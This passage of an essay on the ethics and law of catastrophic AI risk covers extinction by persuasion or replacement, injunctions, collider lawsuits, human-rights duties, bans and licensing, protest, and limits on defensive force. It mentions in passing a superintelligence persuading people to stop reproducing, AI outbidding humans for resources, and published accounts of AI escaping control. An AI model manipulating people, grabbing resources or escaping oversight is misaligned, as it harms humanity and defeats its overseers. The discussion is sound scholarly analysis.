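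Persuasion is harder to rule out. Torres imagines a superintelligence that convinces everyone, with good arguments, that having children is wrong. The last person dies about 120 years later, and on an equivalence view nothing bad has necessarily happened. D'Alessandro doubts that people facing a superhumanly persuasive machine would be choosing freely, and compares their decision to suicides influenced by mental illness or social pressure. If the machine deceived or pressured people, they would have a complaint of their own, but if it only reasoned with them, it is hard to identify anyone whose rights it infringed.

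Humanity could also dwindle without anyone intending it. Suppose people come to prefer AI companions to families, and each generation is half the size of the one before. After 18 generations, or about 540 years, roughly 31,000 people would be left. Torres reports estimates of between 150 and 40,000 for the smallest population with enough genetic diversity to survive. This decline could happen without anyone dying early or losing anything that others owed them.

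Rights matter again when people are pushed into childlessness. D'Alessandro mentions an AI that buys up the resources civilization depends on and prices people out of having children. If machines outbid a couple for every home with a second bedroom, the couple might have a complaint, though the child they never have would not. Nozick might see no injustice if the machines' owners had acquired their wealth fairly, even if every couple on Earth were outbid.

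Replacing people with machines might also preserve what Frick values. He thinks humanity is special because of capacities such as language, rational thought, art and science. Future AI systems might have all of these. Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, which would include such machines. As Finneron-Burns notes, Derek Shiller argued in 2017 that people should engineer their own extinction to free resources for artificial beings with better lives.

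Finneron-Burns would count this as the end of humanity, because her definition of humanity requires human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing. She suggests that the bodies matter because people feel a kinship with their own kind. That kinship is reasonable to care about, but it is an attachment held by living people. If people stopped feeling it, perhaps after a century of living with machines, this reason for resisting replacement would disappear.

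### What a year's delay is worth

The missing right-holders also affect how long people should wait for safer AI. The earlier comparison of a ban's delay with the risk it removes counted only living people. Let *V* be the value of humanity's survival, measured in lives, beyond the lives of those people. Let *d* be the reduction in *p* from a year of safety research, *N* the 8.2 billion people now alive, and *k* the number of times worse it is to kill someone than to fail to save her. On the same assumptions as before, the year's delay is worthwhile if *d*(*kN* + *V*) is at least 62 million, the number of ordinary deaths in a year.

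| What counts | Reduction in *p* needed |
|---|---|
| Living people only, *k* = 1 | 0.76 percentage points |
| Living people only, *k* = 10 | 0.076 percentage points |
| Living people, *k* = 1, and *V* = 8.2 billion | 0.38 percentage points |

As before, removing a 1% risk justifies a year's delay even if only living people count. If the risk is 0.01%, the delay isn't worthwhile in any row, even if it would remove the risk entirely. If *k* is 1, *V* would have to be about 612 billion lives to justify the delay.

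Parfit could easily accept a figure as high as 612 billion, since a billion years of human history would contain many more lives than that. Frick could accept it too if humanity's final value is great enough, but Fanciullo observes that such views leave open how great that value is. Someone who relied only on Scheffler's argument would have to derive the whole figure from the interests of people now alive. Each of them would have to lose about 75 times as much from having no successors as from dying.

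## Injunctions and prohibition

A farmer in Malawi can't make a developer wait a year for safer AI, but a court or a government could. In 1972 the American legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished two main ways in which the law protects people's entitlements. Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants to take something must first get the owner to agree to a price. Under a *liability rule*, they may take it without the owner's consent if they pay a price set by a court. A property rule protects a house, so a stranger can't move into the spare room without the owner's consent, even if he pays a fair rent.

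Courts usually enforce a property rule with an injunction, an order to stop doing something or face fines or jail. Sometimes they refuse an injunction and award money instead. In 1970 New York's highest court refused to close a cement plant that was spreading dust over its neighbours' land. The plant had cost more than $45 million, and the neighbours' permanent losses were $185,000, so the court let the plant keep operating if its owner paid them for those losses.

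Calabresi and Melamed thought a liability rule was useful when many owners would have to agree, because any of them could hold out for a huge price. That seems to favour a liability rule for AI, where 8.2 billion people would have to agree. But nobody could collect compensation after a catastrophe, and an official who charged developers beforehand, as under apocalypse insurance, would have to guess the price. When the harm is irreparable, forbidding it is the only protection that doesn't depend on such a guess.

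The main rights views support different kinds of enforcement. On the risk-right view, a court could stop a developer that can't justify the danger, because the infringement begins with the exposure. On the threshold view, it could do so only if *p* was too high. On the harm-only view, a court could still act before anybody dies, because the state may prevent infringements as well as punish them, and Nozick's argument about harms beyond compensation supports a ban. Contractualists have more reason to want a general limit on total risk than a series of lawsuits. Hansson's rule suggests a licence that requires developers to share the benefits. Someone who insists on consent would forbid the project until people agreed to it.

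### Before anyone is hurt

To sue in an American federal court, a person must have standing: the defendant must have injured her or threaten to injure her, and a ruling must be able to help. If she wants the activity stopped before the trial, she must also show that she is likely to win, that she is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardships favours her and that an injunction would serve the public interest. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm is not enough, and lifted limits on the navy's use of sonar near whales.

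Whether someone suing over a 1% risk of extinction faces a "likely" injury depends on whether the injury is death, which is unlikely, or exposure to the danger, which is certain. A judge would therefore have to choose between the harm-only and risk-right views. The Supreme Court took a position between them in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a 2021 case about credit reports. It held that a risk of future harm can support an injunction if the risk is imminent and substantial enough, but that the risk alone does not entitle anyone to damages.

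Some judges have accepted a lower probability of harm as grounds for an injunction when the harm would be worse. Eric Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes a 1946 Kentucky dispute in which a railway, fearing a landslide, wanted to stop a coal company from removing the pillars that held up its mine. The trial judge thought a landslide would hit a passing train only through a very improbable coincidence, and ruled for the coal company. The appeals court reversed him and wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that principle would also have prohibited the railway from running trains, since they sometimes kill people.

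A 1981 Illinois case offers a more workable principle. A company had buried hazardous waste above an abandoned coal mine, and the state's supreme court ordered it to dig up the waste even though no one had been hurt yet. The majority thought that harm was highly probable. One judge wrote separately that a lower probability should be enough to justify an injunction if the harm would be severe, which is close to multiplying the harm by its probability.

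### The black hole cases

The closest precedents for an AI lawsuit concern the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes protons together. Before it started up in 2008, a few critics feared that it would create a microscopic black hole that would slowly swallow the Earth. Two of them, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, sued in Hawaii (*Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy*, 2008), arguing that the American government had to study the environmental effects first because it had helped pay for the machine.

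Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case that September. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* (2009) notes that the United States had paid about $531 million, less than a tenth of the cost. Gillmor wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but suggested that it belonged in politics. Johnson points out that even if the plaintiffs had won, the law would only have required a pause while officials wrote a report.

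An appeals court upheld the dismissal in *Luis Sancho v. US Department of Energy* (2010) on different grounds, holding that Wagner had no standing. According to the ruling, which Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reproduces, he needed to show a "credible threat of harm" but had at most alleged "potential adverse consequences".

A woman in Germany asked the courts to make her government use its membership of CERN, which runs the collider, to stop the experiments. The Federal Constitutional Court refused to take up her complaint in February 2010. It held that a complainant must explain coherently how the experiment could cause the feared harm, even when that harm is the destruction of the Earth. General distrust of physics was not enough, and she had to address the scientists' counterarguments. The court reasoned that otherwise people could block any research by predicting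 a big enough disaster.

None of these cases led to a trial of the physics, and Johnson doubts that judges could conduct one in the usual way. They can't check the calculations, and every expert has a personal stake, fearing for either their career or their life. The best test of the theories would be to run the experiment. Weighing costs and benefits doesn't help much either. The American judge Richard Posner calculated that an earlier collider on Long Island would produce a net loss of $100 million, counting the risk of extinction. Johnson changed two of Posner's guesses, the value of a life and the yearly benefits of research, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion.

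He therefore proposes that judges examine the people who vouch for an experiment. They could ask how new the theory is, how often the safety argument has changed, and whether scientists would damage their careers by dissenting. For example, physicists first said that colliders couldn't make black holes, then that any black holes would evaporate, and finally, after some doubted the evaporation, that the survival of certain old stars ruled out the danger. A safety team for the Long Island collider said that a risk of at most one in 5,000, under one set of assumptions, left "a comfortable margin of error". It later changed the figure to one in 50,000 and dropped the word "comfortable".

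Johnson takes no position on whether a court should have stopped the collider. He thinks that if judges always refused such cases, scientists would be beyond the law, and that if judges granted an injunction whenever they couldn't follow the science, anyone could halt any complicated project.

### The reactor at Kalkar

The German court had considered a more ordinary danger in 1978. A farmer living near Kalkar, on the lower Rhine, had challenged the permit for a fast breeder reactor, a nuclear reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. The constitution protects life and health, so a lower court asked whether the Atomic Energy Act could allow such a reactor at all.

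The Constitutional Court upheld the Act. It reasoned that requiring legislators to rule out every danger to people's rights with absolute certainty would leave the state hardly able to license any technology. Under the ruling, the state may permit a reactor only if, by the best current science and engineering, a damaging accident is *practically excluded*. Citizens must bear the uncertainty that remains beyond the limits of practical reason. The court did not quantify the acceptable risk, and it expected legislators to reconsider if new knowledge undermined their decision. The reactor was finished in the 1980s but never switched on.

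The Kalkar standard is much stricter for the operator than the collider ruling might suggest. The two decisions are consistent if they apply at different stages. Complainants must first give a coherent account of the danger, and once they have, the state may permit the project only if science can practically exclude the harm.

### What AI developers have admitted

CERN's scientists insisted that there was "no conceivable danger", whereas some employees of AI developers say there is a great deal. Under American federal rules of evidence, a plaintiff can use an employee's statement against the employer if it concerns the employee's job and was made while the employee worked there. Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment research, so a court would probably admit his estimate of more than 10% as evidence against the company, even though he was speaking for himself. The rule would not cover what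 Coxon said after he resigned. The court would not have to accept an admitted statement as true, and Anthropic could call experts who disagree.

A plaintiff suing an AI developer should easily pass the German collider test. Researchers have published detailed accounts of how an AI system could escape control, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that part of such an account can happen. Under the Kalkar standard, a developer could hardly claim that science practically excludes an outcome that its own head of alignment considers more than 10% likely. A developer with good evidence that *p* was one in a million would have a much stronger defense.

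American courts would be harder to persuade. Hubinger also said that today's models pose little risk, so his evidence wouldn't help someone who wanted to stop a current release. The plaintiff would have to point to a particular system that was about to become dangerous, and developers reveal little about systems they are still training. She would also have to identify a law that the developer was about to break. A negligence claim normally requires an injury, so, as Johnson notes, courts rarely issue injunctions against careless conduct that might do harm in future.

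A judge could more easily answer Johnson's questions about the people involved, such as why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, or how much its safety staff would lose if its share price fell. The answers might show that an assurance of safety was unreliable, but they wouldn't show how dangerous the system was.

An injunction also binds only the parties to the case. In the earlier example, if the safer firm's presence had been making its rival less dangerous, an injunction against only the safer firm would raise the total risk from 14% to 20%. This is a strong reason to prefer a law that covers every developer.

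### The right to life in human-rights law

Human-rights treaties might oblige governments to pass such a law. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to life. In General Comment 36, published in 2018, the UN's Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, interpreted that article to mean that states must deal with reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including those from private companies, and that a state can breach the article even if nobody dies. This interpretation is much closer to the risk-right view than American damages law is, although the duty belongs to the state rather than the developer.

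The Committee adds that a state should take reasonable measures to ensure that companies based in its territory don't foreseeably endanger lives abroad. On that reading, the farmer in Malawi has a claim against the American government. But the Committee's General Comments are not binding. The United States has ratified the treaty but declared that its courts can't apply it directly, and it denies that the treaty protects people abroad. China has signed the treaty but not ratified it. The two countries with the leading developers are therefore among the hardest to hold to this duty.

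The European Court of Human Rights has required a government to act on an uncertain danger. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy*, decided in January 2025, people living near Naples complained that criminals had dumped, buried and burned toxic waste there for decades. Nobody could prove that the waste had caused a particular person's cancer. The court held that the residents didn't have to prove this, because the danger to life was serious, genuine and ascertainable, and the authorities had known about it for years. It gave Italy two years to produce a full plan for dealing with the pollution.

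The ruling helps an AI claimant because it did not let the government use scientific uncertainty as an excuse. But in that case, everyone agreed that the waste was there and that its chemicals could cause disease. With AI, experts disagree about whether a system capable of killing everyone will exist, so a court could find the danger genuine but not ascertainable.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, try to close this gap with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. They argue that the principle has become a general principle of international law and that, combined with the right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI that might cause extinction. They need to show only that the risk of extinction isn't zero, not that extinction is probable.

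Druzin and colleagues' argument has two weak points. They acknowledge that lawyers still disagree about the exact content of the precautionary principle, and the best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, covers only "cost-effective measures". A risk above zero is also a very low threshold, which the collider arguably met. Even if they are right that governments have a duty to regulate, a government could satisfy it without a ban, by inspecting developers and licensing those that met a strict standard.

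### A crime of endangering humanity

Executives could personally face criminal charges. Catriona McKinnon (2017), in *Endangering Humanity*, proposes an international crime of "postericide", which she defines as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". She compares it to drunk driving. A prosecutor doesn't have to show that a drunk driver nearly hit anyone, because the law forbids a type of conduct known to be dangerous. International criminal law currently has no such crimes of endangerment, though national laws have many.

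A rival proposal, in *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity*, would punish only the intentional destruction of humanity. It would cover a terrorist who built a doomsday virus, but not a developer who took a 10% risk of killing everyone in the hope of curing cancer. McKinnon's version could cover the developer, because it requires only recklessness.

McKinnon treats security as a public good, something like clean air, that people need to enjoy their other rights. She prefers this to basing the crime on each person's right to security. If people had such a right against other individuals, she argues, a generation that freely stopped having children might be violating it, and everyone might have a duty to reproduce. A rights theorist could reply that her example counts against a right to the survival of the species, but not against a right that nobody expose you to a risk of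 being killed.

It is not clear that AI developers would be guilty of postericide. McKinnon borrows from the philosopher Henry Shue the idea that people may ignore exact probabilities when the possible loss is massive, prevention is affordable, and the mechanism behind the danger is well understood and the conditions for it are developing. Climate change fits this description well, but McKinnon lists AI among the dangers with far less evidence and theory behind them. She also doesn't argue that any actual conduct meets her definition of postericide.

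Criminal liability could also discourage executives from being honest about the risks of AI. An executive acts recklessly only if he is aware of the danger, so his public warnings about extinction would be strong evidence against him. A rival who had always dismissed the danger would be harder to convict. McKinnon raises a related worry, that rich and powerful people might hide what they were doing and so make extinction more likely.

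### Bans, licences and moratoria

Governments could instead regulate AI before anything goes wrong, by prohibiting it, licensing it or imposing a conditional moratorium. A permanent prohibition is the simplest rule, but it would stop even a project with a one-in-a-million risk and a good chance of curing most diseases. Under a licensing system, each developer has to persuade a regulator that its project is safe enough. A conditional moratorium stops everyone until a stated condition is met, such as the scientific consensus and public support that the Statement on Superintelligence requires.

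Licensing works a little like a property rule, except that the regulator gives permission on the public's behalf. How well it protects people depends on how accurately the regulator's tests identify dangerous projects. Suppose one project in ten has a 10% chance of killing everyone and the others have a one-in-a-million chance, so the average risk is about 1%. If the regulator approves all the safer projects and rejects 95% of the dangerous ones, the average risk of an approved project falls to about 0.055%. Getting it down to about 0.01% would require rejecting 99% of the dangerous ones. Nobody has shown that today's safety tests are nearly that accurate.

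If no developer can yet prove that its system is safe, a strict licensing law would stop the same projects as a moratorium. But under licensing, developers could keep applying, and officials would face pressure to approve one of them. A moratorium lets a government settle the safety standard before it considers applications. Leading biologists took a similar approach in 1974, when they asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different species. Most complied, and after a conference at Asilomar in California the following February, scientists resumed most of the work under safety rules. These biologists had much less money at stake than AI companies do.

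The main laws on frontier AI in force in late 2026 are milder than any of these. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. It also allows the European Commission to restrict or recall a model. Druzin and colleagues criticize the Act for not directly addressing extinction, though a code of practice published a few months after their article lists loss of control among the risks developers should assess. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

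The EU Act comes closest to being based on a right not to be endangered, because one of its stated purposes is protecting fundamental rights, which include the right to life. But the Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, and only the attorney general can sue for penalties under California's law. Neither law gives the farmer, or even a resident of Paris or San Francisco, a right to have a dangerous project stopped.

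### When a ban adds to the danger

A ban can also make a catastrophe more likely. Careful developers may obey it while reckless ones move to another country or work in secret, where no outside evaluator can see them. Chips would keep improving during a long moratorium, so the first developer to resume might advance very suddenly. Governments would need power to monitor large data centres, and they could use that power against critics or keep AI for their armies.

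A ban's effect on risk depends on how many developers comply. Suppose an unregulated race carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, a ban that everyone obeys lowers it to 2%, and a ban that a reckless developer evades raises it to 25%. If *c* is the chance that everyone obeys, the expected risk under a ban is 2*c* + 25(1 − *c*) percent, so the ban makes people safer if *c* is above about 22%. A treaty with inspections might reach that figure, but a law in one country probably wouldn't unless that country had most of the world's advanced chips.

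Someone who believes in side constraints might say that the government should ban dangerous AI even if many developers would evade the ban, because only the reckless developers would be answerable for what they built. This argument is less convincing for a government than for a private company. A company can refuse to build dangerous AI and leave its rivals' conduct to others, but a government also has a duty to protect people from those rivals. If it can foresee that a ban will be widely evaded, it should not count the ban as protection.

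## Resistance and liability to defensive harm

People who think their government is failing to protect them from dangerous AI can refuse to work for developers, warn the public, protest and perhaps break a few laws. But the conditions that rights theorists place on self-defence rule out using force against developers, even though people may defend themselves against those who threaten their lives.

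### Refusing, warning and disobeying

Rawls argued in 1971 that citizens of a nearly just society may break the law to protest against a serious injustice if they act openly, avoid violence and accept the punishment. Candice Delmas argues in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) that people often have a duty to resist injustice, and that this duty follows from the same principles philosophers use to explain why people should obey the law. One of these is the Samaritan duty to rescue people from serious danger at a reasonable cost. People can fulfil it by obeying the law, as when a driver pulls over for an ambulance, or by breaking it, as when someone trespasses in a stranger's burning house to save a child. Another is fairness, which forbids people to profit from arrangements that exploit others.

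Both principles apply to AI staff more than to most people. An engineer who thinks her employer's project has a 10% chance of killing everyone can resign, though she would have to make some sacrifice, and if she owns shares in the company, she also profits from the danger. If she thinks the risk is one in a million, she has much less to resist. But Delmas's argument works best when nobody could doubt that the injustice is happening, as with racial segregation. People disagree about whether the danger from AI is real, so a colleague who expects AI to save millions of patients could believe just as sincerely that her duty is to keep working.

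Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Escape Human Control* (2026), has also proposed AI rules for New York City. One resignation changes little if the company can hire a replacement, who may care less about safety, like the man who would have taken George's job. The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* would be much harder to replace if they all refused to train a particular model.

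Employees who stay can report dangers, and California's law protects some of those who do. Leaking is harder to judge. Giving a regulator test results that a company has hidden helps people understand a risk they bear, but publishing a model's weights to expose the company would increase that risk.

Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred argue in *Automation and Its Discontents* that if AI destroys many jobs quickly, workers outside the industry could unite across borders through their labour movements and press governments to ban frontier research, which would incidentally protect everyone from extinction. They suggest that in the short run this might mean supporting faster automation and opposing measures that soften it, because workers won't act until automation hurts them. They grant that this is "ethically dubious" but point out that employers may normally replace workers with machines. An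 employer who automates to cut costs, however, doesn't need the workers to suffer, whereas a campaigner who wants them to suffer so that their anger will be useful is using them in Kerstein's sense. Sterri and Skjelbred also concede that the plan could undermine itself if the workers found out.

### A chain on OpenAI's door

On Saturday 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI, a small group that wants a permanent international ban on AI development, chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. KQED reported that the offices were closed that day, and that protester Guido Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to their lives. According to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026), police told the protesters they could continue on the pavement a few feet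 away, but they refused to move.

Prosecutors charged Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, with four misdemeanours, and she became the first member of the group to stand trial in the city. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that her lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent something worse. The lawyer had also subpoenaed Sam Altman to testify, but the court quashed the subpoena.

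The Judicial Council of California's jury instruction *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025) requires a defendant to prove that she acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm, had no adequate legal alternative and created no greater danger than the one she avoided. She must also prove that she believed her act was necessary, that a reasonable person would have believed so too, and that she did not substantially contribute to the emergency. The last requirement would be a problem for a developer who claimed that the AI race left it no choice but to build.

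Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for Kaufmyn. The jury convicted her on all four counts in June 2026 and rejected her necessity argument, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'*. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that she was sentenced to 14 days in jail, would serve seven of them starting 14 August, and was ordered to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Her lawyer said the judge had dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of First Amendment issues.

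Two parts of the necessity defence look especially difficult in her case, because she could have protested legally on the pavement instead of in the doorway, and padlocking a closed office could hardly have stopped OpenAI from training a model. Peaceful protesters often face the second problem in court, since milder acts can directly prevent less harm.

Some defendants can't put a necessity defence to a jury. The Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)* guides federal trials in the western United States. Under it, the defendant's evidence must first establish every element of the defence when read as favourably to her as possible. But Hoodline (2026) reports that a California appeals court reversed two of the animal-rights activist Wayne Hsiung's convictions over protests at farms because the trial judge had wrongly excluded evidence of necessity.

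The moral case for the blockade is easier to make than the legal one. Rawls regarded civil disobedience as a way of addressing the public, so it can be justified even if it doesn't directly prevent anything. Kaufmyn acted openly, hurt nobody and went to jail for it. San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins replied that protesters may not endanger public safety as a means to an end. Kaufmyn could also have addressed the public from the pavement, though far fewer people would have heard of her.

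### Who is liable

Before the trial, Gazetteer SF quoted the AI researcher David Krueger saying that AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". Krueger urged only nonviolent action, but someone might take the comparison literally. In December 2025 a member of Stop AI made national news when he disappeared after police warned that he was a potentially violent threat to OpenAI. The group uses nonviolent protest, and Kaufmyn has publicly appealed to the missing member to get in touch.

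A real gunman is *liable to defensive harm*, meaning that through his own conduct he has lost his right against harm done in defence of the people he threatens, so a passer-by who knocks him down to protect them doesn't infringe his rights. Defensive harm can also be much milder, such as a fine or the loss of a job, and a person can be liable to a small harm without being liable to a large one.

In *Killing in War* (2009) and earlier articles, Jeff McMahan bases liability on responsibility. In his best-known example, a conscientious driver keeps her car in good repair and drives carefully, but a freak event sends it hurtling towards a pedestrian. She isn't to blame, but she chose to drive, knowing that cars occasionally go out of control, while the pedestrian did nothing to create the danger. McMahan thinks that if one of them has to be harmed, it should be her, so she is liable.

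Jonathan Quong disagrees, arguing in *The Morality of Defensive Force* (2020) that people become liable by treating others as if they lacked rights they actually have. An act treats people this way when, on the evidence available, it would be permissible only if those it threatens had no right against the harm. A soldier whose commanders trick him into shooting at innocent villagers is liable, because shooting would be permissible only if the villagers had lost their right to life. The conscientious driver isn't liable, because careful driving is permissible even though pedestrians have all their rights. Quong still thinks the pedestrian may sometimes defend himself.

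The two accounts differ on AI when *p* is low. If it is one in a million and the benefits are large, the developer resembles the conscientious driver. Quong would probably say nobody at the company is liable, whereas on McMahan's account those responsible would be liable if the project actually went wrong. At 10%, launching without the public's agreement seems permissible only if the public has no right against the danger, so the executives who ordered the launch would probably be liable on Quong's account too.

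Executives usually have the weakest excuse, because they have read the warnings and decide whether to build the AI. An executive has a better excuse if he has good evidence that his company is making a reckless rival less dangerous. An engineer may know as much about the danger, but she is one of thousands of staff, and her job may be to reduce that danger. A retired bus driver whose pension fund holds Anthropic shares may not know that she is an investor.

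Users contribute least. Someone who pays 240 dollars a year to a developer with 50 billion dollars of revenue supplies about one 200-millionth of its income. But the project endangers 8.2 billion people, so if *p* is 1% and we assign her the same fraction of the risk, her share is about 0.4 expected deaths. A theory that based liability on expected deaths would therefore make hundreds of millions of chatbot subscribers liable to serious harm, which is absurd.

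In 2010, Lazar raised a similar problem for McMahan's account of war. If a little responsibility is enough to make someone liable to attack, most taxpayers in an aggressor state are liable, and if liability requires much more, many of its soldiers aren't liable either. Any sensible theory has to imply that chatbot subscribers aren't liable, but one that does so by requiring a large contribution will probably exempt most of a developer's staff as well.

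### Why liability is not permission

It is wrong to harm even a fully liable person for no purpose. If a murderer's gun has jammed and he is running away for good, shooting him saves no one. On McMahan's view, people are liable only to harm that would help to avert the threat. Other philosophers treat this as a requirement separate from liability. On either view, defensive force must meet several conditions, and private violence against AI developers meets none of them.

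Self-defence normally requires an imminent threat, one that will strike before anybody else can deal with it. No one can point to an AI system that is about to kill everyone. Even Hubinger thinks today's models pose little risk. Even if the last chance to prevent a catastrophe comes years before it happens, governments and courts can also act in those years, and imminence matters largely because it leaves them no time to do so.

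For the same reason, violence isn't *necessary*. A defender must choose the least harmful means that would work, and lawful means are still available. Illinois and California have passed laws, Anthropic has postponed training a model, and most Americans in the Future of Life Institute's poll wanted stronger limits. These efforts may prove too weak, but people can still strengthen them.

Defensive force is also justified only if it has a reasonable *prospect of success*. Disarming a gunman ends the danger, but the danger from AI comes from thousands of people in several companies and countries, and others would soon replace anyone who was harmed. Violence would discredit peaceful campaigners and drive research into secrecy, and the most careful researchers might be the first to quit. Overall, violence would probably leave the risk unchanged or increase it.

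*Proportionality* compares the harm a defender does with the harm he prevents. Having 8.2 billion lives at stake doesn't make his act proportionate if he has no good reason to expect it to reduce the risk, because the number of lives magnifies an increase in risk as much as a decrease. The harm he would do is also far more certain than the harm he fears. If he puts the overall risk at about 1%, as in the earlier example of someone unsure about *p*, then on that estimate there is a 99% chance that he would hurt people to prevent a catastrophe that wouldn't have happened anyway.

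Sterri and Skjelbred make a related objection to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's proposal to let AI accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm much more likely for the sake of a distant goal that may never be achieved and may not be needed. An attack on a company would also endanger cleaners, visitors and neighbours, who have done nothing to make themselves liable to defensive harm.

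Finally, a private attacker has no *legitimate authority*. He would be acting on his own estimate of *p* on behalf of billions of people who never asked him to, which is what he accuses the developer of doing. If he may do this, so may someone who believes that each day of delay in building AI causes 170,000 deaths and that safety campaigners are to blame. People with such different estimates need courts, elections and treaties to settle what to do, because each side can believe it is defending the innocent.

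### Does the rights view prove too much?

A critic can use these conclusions to attack the claim that building dangerous AI violates people's rights. A bystander may use force to stop a man from playing Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger. If a developer at *p* = 10% is doing something similar to everyone on Earth, bystanders should be entitled to use force against its staff. They plainly aren't, so the critic concludes that the developer isn't violating anyone's rights.

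But the two cases differ on every condition for using defensive force. The roulette player is one man with one gun, he is about to fire, and taking the gun away ends the danger. People also aren't generally entitled to enforce their rights privately. For example, Ana has a right to her twenty dollars, but she may not break into Ben's house to get it.

The critic could answer that the conditions might change. If a man were about to press a button that everyone knew would kill the whole world, and a bystander could stop him only by tackling him, the rights view would allow the tackle. So would nearly every other moral theory except strict pacifism, and few people would count that against any of them. Consequentialists have more trouble with the objection, because they can condemn violence against developers only by appealing to its results. A rights theorist can add that the staff have rights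 too, that most have done little to lose them, and that nobody has authorized the attacker to decide for everyone else.

### Force by states

Governments can meet some of the conditions that private people can't. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted states to enforce the halt through international agreements and to be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, even in a country that had not signed. He has since stressed that he meant enforcement by states and opposes violence by individuals.

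A treaty would largely settle the question of authority among its members, because they would have agreed to inspections and enforcement. It could also restrain every developer at once, and members could try inspections and sanctions before force. A country that never signed would not have agreed to this, and the UN Charter forbids attacking it except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Lawyers disagree about whether self-defence covers threats that are not yet imminent.

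When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later argued that the bombing had pushed Iraq into a secret nuclear weapons programme. An attack on a data centre could likewise push AI research into secrecy.

A strike could also start a nuclear war, and Yudkowsky accepts some risk of that to prevent extinction. Suppose a strike would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by two percentage points, preventing 164 million expected deaths. If a nuclear war would kill five billion people, the strike saves lives on average only if it has less than about a 3.3% chance of causing one. Someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent could accept a much higher chance. But a nuclear war would leave survivors, so a state that launched the strike would be risking some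 people's lives to protect others, unlike an AI developer that forestalls a more reckless rival.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on deterrence. They expect that if one state tries to gain a dominant lead in AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, covertly if possible and by attacking data centres if necessary. Because each state can foresee this, each should be deterred from trying. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If the threat works, nobody is harmed, and if it is carried out, disabling machines is far more proportionate than destroying cities.

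The proposal does worse on authority, because each state would judge its rivals' projects for itself and might attack one out of fear of losing power. States would also make mistakes. Suppose again that one project in ten is dangerous, and that a state's spies flag 95% of the dangerous projects and 5% of the safe ones. About a third of the flagged projects would then be safe. A state that acted on such a mistake would be attacking another country over a safe project, whereas a regulator that wrongly refuses a licence can reconsider on appeal.
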